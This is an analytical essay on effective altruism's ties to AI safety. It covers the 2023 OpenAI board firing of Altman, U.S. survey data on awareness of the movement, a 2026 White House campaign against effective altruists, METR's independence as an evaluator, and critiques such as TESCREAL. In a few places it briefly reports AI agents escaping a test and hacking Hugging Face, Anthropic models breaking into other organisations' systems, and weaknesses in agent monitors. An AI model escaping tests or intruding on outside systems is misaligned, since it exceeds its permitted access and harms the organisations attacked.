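Semafor also counted D'Angelo, but on weaker grounds. He had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook and sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, and he had voiced similar worries about AI. In September 2023 OpenAI had told a journalist that none of its directors were effective altruists and that their dealings with the movement mostly concerned AI safety. The first claim is hard to accept for McCauley, who helped govern one of the movement's main charities.

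### The story in the press

Roberts wrote his newsletter three days after the firing, and opened it with the coincidence that two startups run by men named Sam had come to grief in successive Novembers. He pointed out that both companies had links to effective altruism. He admitted that it was hard to know how much the movement had contributed to the trouble at OpenAI, but predicted that the affair would make it even less popular. He also quoted Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who wrote that if this really was an "EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had burned $80 billion of value. ("Decel" is a hostile word for someone who wants to slow AI down.)

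Semafor called the OpenAI board dispute effective altruism's second major crisis in a year. It quoted Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, as saying that the dispute showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world shouldn't rely on them. Semafor presented this as a prominent backer doubting whether companies should be run according to effective altruist principles.

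Tallinn's remark can also support the case for binding law. Investors and employees can overturn a voluntary safety arrangement within a week, whatever the directors believe, but legislation would be harder to overturn. Tallinn assumed that effective altruism had motivated OpenAI's governance, but he wasn't on the board and told Semafor he was still confused about what had happened, so his remark is weak evidence of why the directors acted.

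CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) reviewed several other explanations. Reuters had reported that a research advance called Q* might have alarmed the board, but other sources played this down. In another account, Altman reportedly complained that an academic paper by Toner was too hard on OpenAI and too kind to Anthropic, and then allegedly tried to remove her from the board. CJR said Toner was seen as a leading effective altruist and wanted to go slowly, while Altman wanted to go fast. It also quoted the technology analyst Benedict Evans, who thought the whole dispute came from an attempt to slow AI down.

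The directors were partly to blame for these stories because they accused a famous executive of dishonesty without giving an example. Reporters then looked for a motive in the directors' backgrounds and easily found links to effective altruism.

### What the directors and later inquiries said

After Altman's return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm traced the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, and found that their original announcement had accurately described their reasons. It also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) noted that the firm also concluded that the directors had broad discretion to fire Altman, but that his conduct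 "did not mandate removal".

OpenAI didn't release the full report, as the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* noted at the time. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI #16*, reads a 2026 New Yorker article on the subject as showing that the review looked mainly for possible crimes and avoided the wider question of Altman's honesty. Some board members told the magazine that doubts about the review might make another necessary. OpenAI's summary of the review is not strong evidence by itself, because the company had just reinstated Altman and had an interest in telling customers that its products were safe.

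Sworn testimony from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is better evidence. In an October 2025 deposition, reproduced on LessWrong as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever confirmed that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman. According to RTÉ, he said at the trial in May 2026 that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors of Altman's "consistent pattern of lying". The memo also described Altman as setting his executives against one another.

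Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns. She said there was "no one single cause", but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley similarly testified that the directors doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them, and that OpenAI's senior leaders had also raised concerns (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

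Witnesses without known ties to effective altruism described some of the same conduct. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer during the dispute, testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Shivon Zilis, a former director, said the whole board had voiced extreme concern when OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling the directors (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, 2026). The same trial notes record that Toner learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter. Zilis has four children with Musk, so she wasn't a neutral witness. Murati's evidence is harder to dismiss because she also criticised the board's handling of the firing and had wanted Altman back.

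Altman told the court that he was honest and trustworthy. He said the directors had offered little justification beyond saying he had been less than forthcoming, Quartz (2026) reported. The jury sided with OpenAI on Musk's claim that the company had betrayed its charitable purpose, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right about Altman.

Safety did matter to the directors, but mostly as a question of whether they could trust Altman. The New Yorker reported that Microsoft had released an early version of a model in India without a required safety review, and that Altman didn't mention this to the board during many hours of briefing. McCauley, who learned of the release from an employee, testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just as the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher. Sutskever concluded that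 Altman's conduct created a poor environment for building safe general AI.

WilmerHale therefore seems to have separated trust from safety too sharply. The directors' job was to make sure that OpenAI's technology benefited humanity, and they couldn't do it if the chief executive withheld information from them. But they could want honest information about safety without wanting to slow the research.

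### How far effective altruism explains the decision

Removing Altman took four votes on the six-member board, so Toner and McCauley couldn't have done it by themselves. They needed D'Angelo and Sutskever, and Sutskever started the process. He shared many effective altruists' fears about AI, but his complaint was about how Altman treated colleagues and the board. On the day they removed Altman, the directors gave his lack of candour as their reason, and those who testified under oath more than two years later gave much the same reason.

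The directors arguably had an interest in describing the dispute as one about honesty, since admitting to a plan to slow AI down would have made them look like ideologues who had put an $80 billion company at risk. But if honesty was a cover story, they would have had to settle on it before the public row began, and Murati's testimony would have to match it by chance.

Effective altruism more plausibly influenced what the directors were prepared to risk. Employees wrote in their letter that the board had said allowing the company to be destroyed could be "consistent with" its mission. That position makes sense to someone who thinks a badly run AI company might kill everyone, but also to any director who takes literally the nonprofit's duty to humanity rather than to Microsoft. A more conventional board might have reached the same view of Altman but kept him on to protect the company's valuation.

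A director from the effective altruism movement had resisted Altman on governance years before Toner and McCauley did. Karnofsky, who had joined the board with Open Philanthropy's grant, objected when Altman created the for-profit arm because he thought the deal undervalued the nonprofit. The New Yorker, as quoted by Zvi, reported that Karnofsky voted against the plan but the minutes recorded an abstention. OpenAI replied that several employees remember him abstaining.

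The board's contact with Anthropic after the firing has also encouraged suspicion. In *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, Drew reports Sutskever's testimony that the two companies discussed a merger and that Anthropic was at first excited by the idea. Sutskever recalled that Toner suggested the merger and that the other directors were much more supportive of it than he was. Toner has denied both points, the Marketing AI Institute reports. Even if Sutskever remembers correctly, the directors considered the merger after the firing, when the company was in crisis, which doesn't show why they had dismissed its chief executive.

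On this evidence, effective altruism helps explain who sat on the board and perhaps why they were willing to put so much money at risk, but it explains little about why they fired Altman. The story of an effective altruist coup persisted despite this evidence. In an EA Forum discussion of *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*, one commenter complained that the story had become many people's "cached explanation", one they repeat without thinking. The commenter also regretted that people doing good work at OpenAI seemed to dislike the movement. This is one person's impression, but dislike among AI researchers could matter more to the field than bad press.

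### How many people have heard of effective altruism

Most Americans have never heard of effective altruism. The best evidence comes from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and does much of its work on the movement's causes. Its newest survey, from February to April 2025, covered about 5,600 American adults. Twelve percent claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but 8 percent claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up. Only 1 or 2 percent could explain even loosely what effective altruism meant, and less than 1 percent could explain it clearly.

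Surveys without such checks give much higher figures. In 2023 YouGov reported that 22 percent of 1,000 Americans were familiar with effective altruism. *Are 1-in-5 Americans familiar with EA?* (Moss 2023) calls this extremely unlikely, because 19 percent had merely claimed to know the term in Rethink Priorities' own survey of 6,130 people in April 2022. It reports that in October 2023 about 3 percent seemed to understand the term, or 1 percent on a stricter test, with no sign of a dramatic rise since the spring of 2022. FTX collapsed between those dates, so the scandal introduced few Americans to the movement.

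More people know the names in the scandals. In the 2025 survey, 62 percent recognised OpenAI, 20 percent Bankman-Fried and 16 percent FTX. Recognition of FTX was three percentage points lower than in Rethink Priorities' survey of 4,890 adults in the summer of 2024.

FTX seems to have hurt effective altruism's reputation among people who know of both. *Pulse 2024* found that nine survey respondents alluded to FTX when they explained effective altruism, and all nine viewed the movement negatively. They made up over half of the respondents with a negative view. In 2025, among people who could explain the term clearly, those who had heard of FTX rated the movement 4.4 on average, compared with 5.6 among those who hadn't.

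These comparisons rest on only about 56 to 112 respondents, or 1 to 2 percent of 5,600. People who follow business news may also differ from others in ways that affect their view of a philanthropic movement. None of these surveys sampled the same people before and after the collapse, which would have been a better test of whether it changed their minds. The damage was also limited, since 65 to 70 percent of those who knew of effective altruism in 2025 still viewed it favourably.

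None of the surveys asked whether people connect effective altruism with AI. The closest was the 2025 survey, in which people who hadn't heard of the movement read a description that listed risks from AI among its causes. Fifty-seven percent responded positively and 7 percent negatively, but the description also mentioned global poverty and factory farming, so the answers don't show what people thought of the AI work. All these surveys were American, and there seems to be no comparable one for Britain.

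People can hardly hold effective altruism against AI safety researchers if they don't know what it is. Judging by the awareness figures, probably no more than one or two American adults in a hundred could have done so by name in early 2025. That survey predates the White House's attacks on the movement, which may have raised the number. The few who know of effective altruism are more often men, aged 25 to 45, well paid and highly educated, and graduates of elite universities are especially likely to know of it. Technology companies, newspapers and government offices recruit many of their staff from the same group, so the movement's reputation could affect AI safety even though most voters have never heard of it.

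## The Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism

The name "effective altruism" mattered to officials in Washington before most voters had heard it. In October 2023, a month before the OpenAI board dispute, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI policy fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The fellows worked in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics complained that people preoccupied with extinction were advising the officials who would write the rules on AI. They feared that the fellows would distract officials from harms AI was already causing, and that licensing rules would protect the leading AI companies, some of which had ties to Open Philanthropy.

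Scientific societies have paid for fellows in Congress since the 1970s, but in this case a single foundation with firm views about the dangers of AI supplied much of the money.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as Trump's AI czar, later made a broader charge against organisations linked to effective altruism. Scribner reports that Sacks places them in a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation and could make the United States less competitive. The phrase echoes Eisenhower's warning about a "military-industrial complex" and implies that people who warn about AI make their living by doing so.

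Sacks lost his job as czar in March 2026. The White House then became less hostile to oversight, which Tina Nguyen of The Verge, quoted in The Week's *AI*, a digest of American commentary, attributes partly to his departure. Officials began to consider a formal government review of new models before release, partly because the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos had frightened the national security agencies. So some officials were worried about advanced AI months before the administration turned against effective altruism.

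### September 2026

The campaign followed two events in July. OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face, and senior figures at several AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* lists Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI among the signatories. The signatories said that society might need the option of buying time to deal with emerging risks, but that competition made it hard for any company to slow down by itself.

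On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reproduces his posts on X, in which he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Coxon thought Anthropic's efforts were sincere, but that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people unless governments stepped in or all the companies slowed down together.

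Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on 12 September. He described large benefits from AI as well as dangers, and called on the industry to slow down so that people could learn to control what it was building. As a first step, he wanted AI companies to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Anthropic had already asked one such evaluator, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), to investigate four incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into other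 organisations' systems. METR tests what advanced AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them.

The New York Post then published a report on METR's connections to effective altruism. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) repeated the report's main points on 16 September and concluded that METR was not as independent as advertised. On the Monday after Amodei's essay, the Substack writer Kevin Bass went further, accusing Anthropic of using fear of AI to raise the value of shares that ultimately paid for METR. His post on X drew nearly five million views.

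That same Monday, 14 September, Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that robots would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax". On social media he compared fears about AI to "Russiagate" and to his own impeachments. Around the same time, a Pentagon account on X posted the words "Americanism, not effective altruism" over a picture of Trump saluting. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. According to *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026), by 17 September the posts amounted to a meme campaign in which the administration cast effective altruists as the enemy.

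A memo attacking the movement began to circulate inside the White House the following week. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work at the White House. The memo is therefore evidence of what some of Trump's allies wanted him to think, not of official policy. The adviser describes effective altruism as a cultish fringe that "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts foreigners before citizens and shrimp before families. The adviser also mentions Bankman-Fried, and brings up abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds" without tying Amodei directly to any of those three.

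The memo names Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the effective altruist network, and it calls their family and professional ties "the Anthropic knot". Daniela Amodei is in fact married to Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy. But the memo exaggerates when it puts Dario Amodei at the foundation of the movement, since others founded GiveWell and Giving What We Can. Daniela Amodei had told Wired in 2025, well before the campaign, that she didn't identify with the term "effective altruism".

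### China and unelected influence

The administration's strongest argument is that if Chinese developers don't slow down, an American slowdown would give China the lead without making anyone safer. That lead would matter if very capable AI brings military and economic power. Someone who believes AI is dangerous can also hold this view, and might even want the United States to build the most dangerous systems first because they trust it more than China to handle them.

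"Pacing the Frontier" made much the same argument about companies, that none could safely slow down alone, but it concluded that they needed a way to slow down together. In late September Amodei and Sam Altman took this argument to the UN Security Council, where both said that no state or company could manage the risks by itself, according to ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026). Trump rejected an international slowdown. He would be right to do so if nobody could check whether China was keeping to it. If inspectors could check, for example by monitoring large data centres, his refusal would give up a chance to reduce the danger while keeping most of the American lead. Whether he is right therefore depends on technology and diplomacy, not on who funded the people who proposed the slowdown.

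Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax is much weaker than the China argument, which doesn't depend on it. OpenAI itself had reported that its agents broke into another company. This was a real loss of control, though it doesn't show that AI will ever take over. The White House later asked for some of what Amodei had proposed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an agreement with it to carry out independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The administration would have had little reason to want these evaluations if it were sure the danger was a hoax.

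The second argument is about who makes the decisions. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir and an ally of Trump, compared AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. He wrote that Lenin's vanguard claimed to know the inevitable course of history, and that the new vanguard claims to know humanity's probabilities. In his view, both conclude that a few enlightened people must restrain everyone else for their own good. Nolan and Forlini quote a similar complaint from Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, who accused effective altruism of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to force the American military into submission.

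This criticism has some merit. A handful of donors chose AI safety as a cause, built up the organisations that study it and paid for advisers in Congress. Voters had no say in this, and the estimates that persuaded the donors depended on guesses nobody can test. A citizen can reasonably want to know who pays the person drafting an AI bill in a senator's office.

Disclosure would deal with much of the problem, but the other side should disclose its interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, Palantir sells software to the military, and Huang's company sells the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold. They are also unelected. Sankar's comparison also doesn't fit the people who asked for a slowdown in September very well. According to Curi and Caputo, they included Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Altman is unlikely to be part of an effective altruist vanguard,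 since a board with two directors close to the movement removed him from his job for a few days in 2023.

The movement also has critics outside Trump's side. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were crazy and dangerous, and that what they say about AI safety is false. The donor's financial interest in the industry is a reason for some caution about this opinion, but doesn't by itself make it wrong.

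### Replies from Singer and The Economist

Singer writes that he first took the Pentagon's slogan for satire. He asks whether the department has nothing more important to do than oppose people who want to help others effectively, and how a government that created a Department of Government Efficiency can be against effectiveness. He notes that The Life You Can Save, the charity he founded, has raised more than $140 million for work on health, education and poverty. He thinks the administration objects only to the movement's concern about AI.

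Singer's defence of the movement's charities is a good answer to the memo, whose author mocks effective altruists for caring about foreigners. Someone who gives a tenth of her salary for malaria nets doesn't deserve to be called a conspirator. But his defence doesn't answer the argument about China or settle whether a few donors have too much influence over AI policy.

Much of the campaign fits The Economist's remark that critics find it easier to attack the people than the argument. People can come to believe true things through friendship, fashion or grant funding, so these influences don't show that a belief is false. Even if everything in the memo were true, it wouldn't settle whether Coxon's former colleagues have a way to keep a superintelligent system under control. Hubinger, who works on the problem, thinks they don't.

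A reader who believes in the danger only because many experts do should still care how those experts reached their views. If a hundred researchers all learned to worry from the same forum and the same book, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had come to worry independently. The campaign's better critics could have made this argument. It would give readers reason to put less weight on some expert opinion, but not on the experiments, the break-ins or the judgement of scientists such as Hinton, who became worried late and outside the movement.

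### How independent METR is

An evaluator's connections matter much more than a philosopher's. Anyone can read and judge an argument about superintelligence, but METR's reports on AI companies rest partly on confidential information. Outsiders can't repeat that work, so they have to trust METR, and its funding and friendships are part of the evidence about whether they should.

Some of the personal ties are close. METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center. Paul Christiano, who led the center, was a former housemate of Dario Amodei and later became a trustee of Anthropic's trust. METR's staff also includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. Ajeya Cotra, a member of its technical staff, used to work at Open Philanthropy.

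Other criticisms of METR in the Post's list, as The Blaze repeats it, show very little. One is that METR's chief scientist and several employees came from the University of Oxford, where most people have nothing to do with effective altruism. Another is the claim that Beth Barnes, METR's founder, had close ties to the movement as a student. Even if she did, that is weak evidence that she would go easy on an AI company. In TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, Barnes said she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and left in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral outsider should do the testing.

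Bass claims a financial link running from Dustin Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic to the Good Ventures foundation and Coefficient Giving, and from them to METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the claim without checking it but gives some background. Forbes reported that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit in early 2025, and later estimated the stake at no more than 0.8 percent of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, that would be worth up to $7.7 billion. Moskovitz replied that the shares are all in the foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares had not gone to his organisation.

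Only the last link in the chain is doubtful. METR names many of its donors on its website, and neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is among them. The list begins with the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, and includes Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute. But METR also thanks "many others", so the list can't rule out the link. It gives no amounts, so it doesn't show how much METR depends on any one donor.

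The list does show a different connection to Anthropic's investors. METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes the wealth of Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first investment round. METR also thanks the pooled funds of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which both grew out of effective altruism. The critics are therefore right that some of METR's money comes from the movement and from at least one Anthropic investor, but the route Bass described remains unproven.

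METR states that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and that it cannot take donations made by their employees or at their direction. The second rule excludes the Amodeis and Karnofsky, who all work at Anthropic, but as worded it doesn't exclude investors or former employees. METR also uses large quantities of free tokens, the units in which companies charge for the use of their models. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* on the EA Forum, Barnes explained that METR needs people who understand the newest safety research and must therefore compete with AI companies to hire them. The shared background thus exists partly because few people elsewhere have the skills the work requires.

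Protos also wrongly gives METR's funding as $142 million a year. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, and Protos doubled that figure. But donors often spread a commitment over several years, and METR may not raise as much in the following six months.

METR's reliance on AI companies for access probably threatens its independence more than donations do. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them. An evaluator that offends a company may not be invited back. Reuters had reported days earlier that both companies wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets.

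The arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 is better than that. Six METR employees received desks, company laptops and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the six are kept separate even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

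METR's published work is some evidence that it doesn't flatter Anthropic. In March 2026 one of its staff reported new vulnerabilities in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* pointed out that Anthropic had based a conclusion about risk mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees. In November METR judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for a related assessment, so readers still had to take much on trust.

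The campaign's two suspicions about METR, that its staff are doomers and that they are Anthropic's friends, also seem to conflict. Doomers would be inclined to exaggerate the danger of Anthropic's models, whereas friends of the company would play it down. Bass combines the suspicions in a theory that alarm about AI in general makes the technology look powerful, while favorable reviews make Anthropic look like the safe company to buy it from. That is possible, but it doesn't easily explain METR's criticisms of Anthropic.

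The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that AI companies let evaluators interview staff in private, publish promptly and disclose what they were not allowed to see. These rules would help with any evaluator, whatever its philosophy. In the New York Times, Dean Ball, who had advised Trump's White House on AI, and Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden's, went further and proposed mandatory audits by independent expert bodies under government supervision. If METR is too close to Anthropic, the natural remedy is an evaluator that Anthropic doesn't choose. That would mean more government oversight of AI than the people behind the campaign seem to want.

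### Whether the campaign worked

Nolan and Forlini report that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the campaign began. They cite a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The campaign clearly hadn't dispelled most people's fears. Concern about AI also seems to extend well beyond the vanguard Sankar described, although people who see a risk don't necessarily support any particular law.

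The poll can't show that the campaign made people more afraid, because it measured concern only once. Measuring a change would require an earlier poll that asked the same question. Even a clear rise would have several possible causes, because Coxon's resignation, the hacking incidents and Amodei's essay all reached the public in the same few weeks. Concern might have risen even faster without the campaign. Researchers could better test the campaign's effect by showing the Pentagon's slogan to a random half of a sample and comparing the two halves. They could also repeat the 2025 survey, in which only one or two percent of Americans could explain what effective altruism was, to find out whether the White House has made the movement better known.

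There is more evidence about the views of people whose opinions directly affect AI safety work. Curi and Caputo report that White House officials had advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump months earlier because they thought Amodei "a little too weird" for him. They also describe a wider distaste in Trump's circle for Anthropic's liberal, Californian staff. It is hard to say how much of this is about effective altruism, since Anthropic had also fallen out with the administration over other matters that year.

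Elsewhere the campaign seems to have done its targets little harm in its first two months. METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted testimony to the Senate on 30 September about incidents involving AI agents. Anthropic gave METR's staff their desks two weeks later. In November Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in its stock market launch, which the Associated Press called the biggest such offering ever, although Curi and Caputo had thought the attacks might worry investors. The damage may come more slowly, for instance if Republican staff in Congress stop meeting with safety researchers, or if young conservatives decide that the field is not for them. Nolan and Forlini report that some people fear the attacks could break up the emerging agreement between the parties on AI rules.

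News agencies carried the story well beyond the United States, and Chinese media covered it too. Readers in many countries may therefore have first heard of effective altruism as something the Trump administration opposed.

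## Criticism from researchers, and proposals to separate AI safety from effective altruism

Researchers criticised effective altruism's role in AI safety years before the White House did, and mostly for different reasons. Trump's allies fear that the movement will slow American AI development. The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru thinks it has helped to spread harmful systems, and other critics think it has grown too close to AI companies to restrain them. Some effective altruists accept part of this criticism, and a few have proposed making AI safety a separate field.

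### Money and present harms

Gebru lost her job at Google over a paper on the risks of large language models. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), she described effective altruists as an overwhelmingly white and male group based largely in Oxford and Silicon Valley. She wrote that their ideology was driving the AI research agenda and creating a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety.

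AlgorithmWatch puts Open Philanthropy's spending on alignment research at $336 million, and some critics suspect that funders influence results. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about the technology's future, has taken money from Effective Altruism Funds. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers think the movement may have influenced the group's survey questions about existential risk. Grace, the group's lead researcher, replied that there should be at least one survey of whether AI researchers worry about this risk. That's a reasonable case for asking about it, but it doesn't show that the questions were well designed.

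Roytburg and Miller call the general complaint the "distraction argument". Critics argue that talent, money and attention are limited, so devoting them to improbable future disasters leaves less for the people AI already harms, many of whom belong to marginalised groups. Roytburg and Miller don't judge the argument, but other researchers have tested parts of it.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe draw public attention away from present harms. People who saw such warnings worried more about catastrophe, but no less about present harms. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, which quotes Hoes giving the sample as 10,800 people, treats this as a refutation of the distraction argument. Hoes made a narrower claim, telling the University of Zurich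 that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiment doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Even if the public can worry about both kinds of risk, a funder with a fixed budget has to choose between them.

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, overtaking ethics papers. The share of ethics papers stayed at roughly 5 to 7 percent while the conferences grew, so their number almost quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213. Ethics research might still have grown faster without competition from safety.

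Silva's figures also cast doubt on the idea that safety research is mostly speculative. Interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training accounted for 72 percent of the safety papers, and researchers can study all three using existing models. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers dealt mainly with controlling AI, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Silva counted only conference papers, and research posted on forums or company websites may look different. Gebru's side can also point out that only 11 percent of the safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of the ethics papers.

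Safety grants take money from research on present harms only if the donors would otherwise have funded that research. Moskovitz and Tuna's grantmakers compared AI with causes such as malaria and factory farming. If they had rejected AI safety, they would probably have given more to those causes rather than to research on biased face recognition. A government regulator with a fixed staff, however, may well have to drop one problem to work on another.

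Companies can neglect present harms by how they define safety. AI companies have frameworks that set out when they would hold back a dangerous model. Silva notes that most of these frameworks cover weapons, hacking and loss of control but have no threshold for racial discrimination, with NVIDIA's and Cohere's as exceptions. This omission is better evidence for the distraction argument than anything about public opinion, although the companies might have left discrimination out even if nobody had worried about extinction.

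Gebru's charge about speed has to be judged on different evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the theory that talk of extinction attracts investors by creating hype. It suggests a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development that followed made more people worry. This answers the theory about hype well, but it doesn't address direct funding. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and FTX's investment in Anthropic helped pay for AI development, whatever the funders intended.

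### TESCREAL

In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres extended the criticism to the movement's intellectual ancestry. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Extropians and cosmists have similar but more ambitious aims, and singularitarians look forward to machines that surpass human intelligence. Gebru and Torres group the seven together because, in their view, they share origins and overlap heavily.

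*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute DAIR, presents Gebru and Torres's paper as an explanation of why companies want to build general AI. Gebru and Torres argue that the pursuit of general AI is rooted in the ideas of twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenicists, who ranked people by their supposed worth and wanted to breed a better population. They also argue that racism, ableism and similar attitudes remain widespread among the people pursuing general AI. In their view, these people use the language of safety to escape accountability while their systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. Silva, who accepts the argument, says that the TESCREAL ideologies promise a paradise and threaten an apocalypse, and that the threat makes believers want to build the technology first.

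The paper's history is partly right. Globaia, which has summarised the paper for general readers, says that Julian Huxley, a biologist and prominent eugenicist, coined the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Some interest in eugenics continues today, and Transformer notes that LessWrong hosts posts about "techno-eugenics" alongside its discussions of alignment.

But an idea with objectionable origins can still be true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, both eugenicists, developed the statistics of correlation, which researchers now use to detect racial bias. Turing and Wiener expected trouble from intelligent machines before effective altruism or longtermism existed. Singer's drowning child argument depends on the premise that a distant stranger's life matters as much as a neighbour's, which is hard to reconcile with ranking people by worth.

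The bundle also groups people who want opposite things. The idea that fear of apocalypse makes people race to build AI fits the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic fairly well, but not Yudkowsky, who thinks that any superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, or campaigners who want to stop its development altogether. Globaia cautions that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all of the views, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to the ideologies. If so, critics of a particular researcher's work still have to show that the tradition influenced it.

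Silva looked for such an influence across the whole field. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race in their abstracts, and none named Black communities. The paper acknowledges that this gap is partly due to its definitions, which normally classify research on social bias as ethics rather than safety. Silva therefore also checked the vocabulary of the abstracts. Of 254 papers focused on race, only 3 described racial harm in the language of safety, even though some of the 254 dealt with safety measures, such as toxicity filters, that harm speakers of African American English. These results are good evidence that safety researchers neglect a real problem, but much weaker evidence of a eugenic inheritance, because ordinary academic specialisation could produce the same counts.

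Gebru and Torres's practical advice is closer to AI safety than their account of where the fear of superintelligence comes from suggests. They urge researchers to work on defined tasks, for which people can develop safety protocols, instead of trying to build a system that knows everything. In 2012 Karnofsky likewise criticised Yudkowsky's institute for planning a powerful general agent when a more limited tool might be safer.

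### A small network

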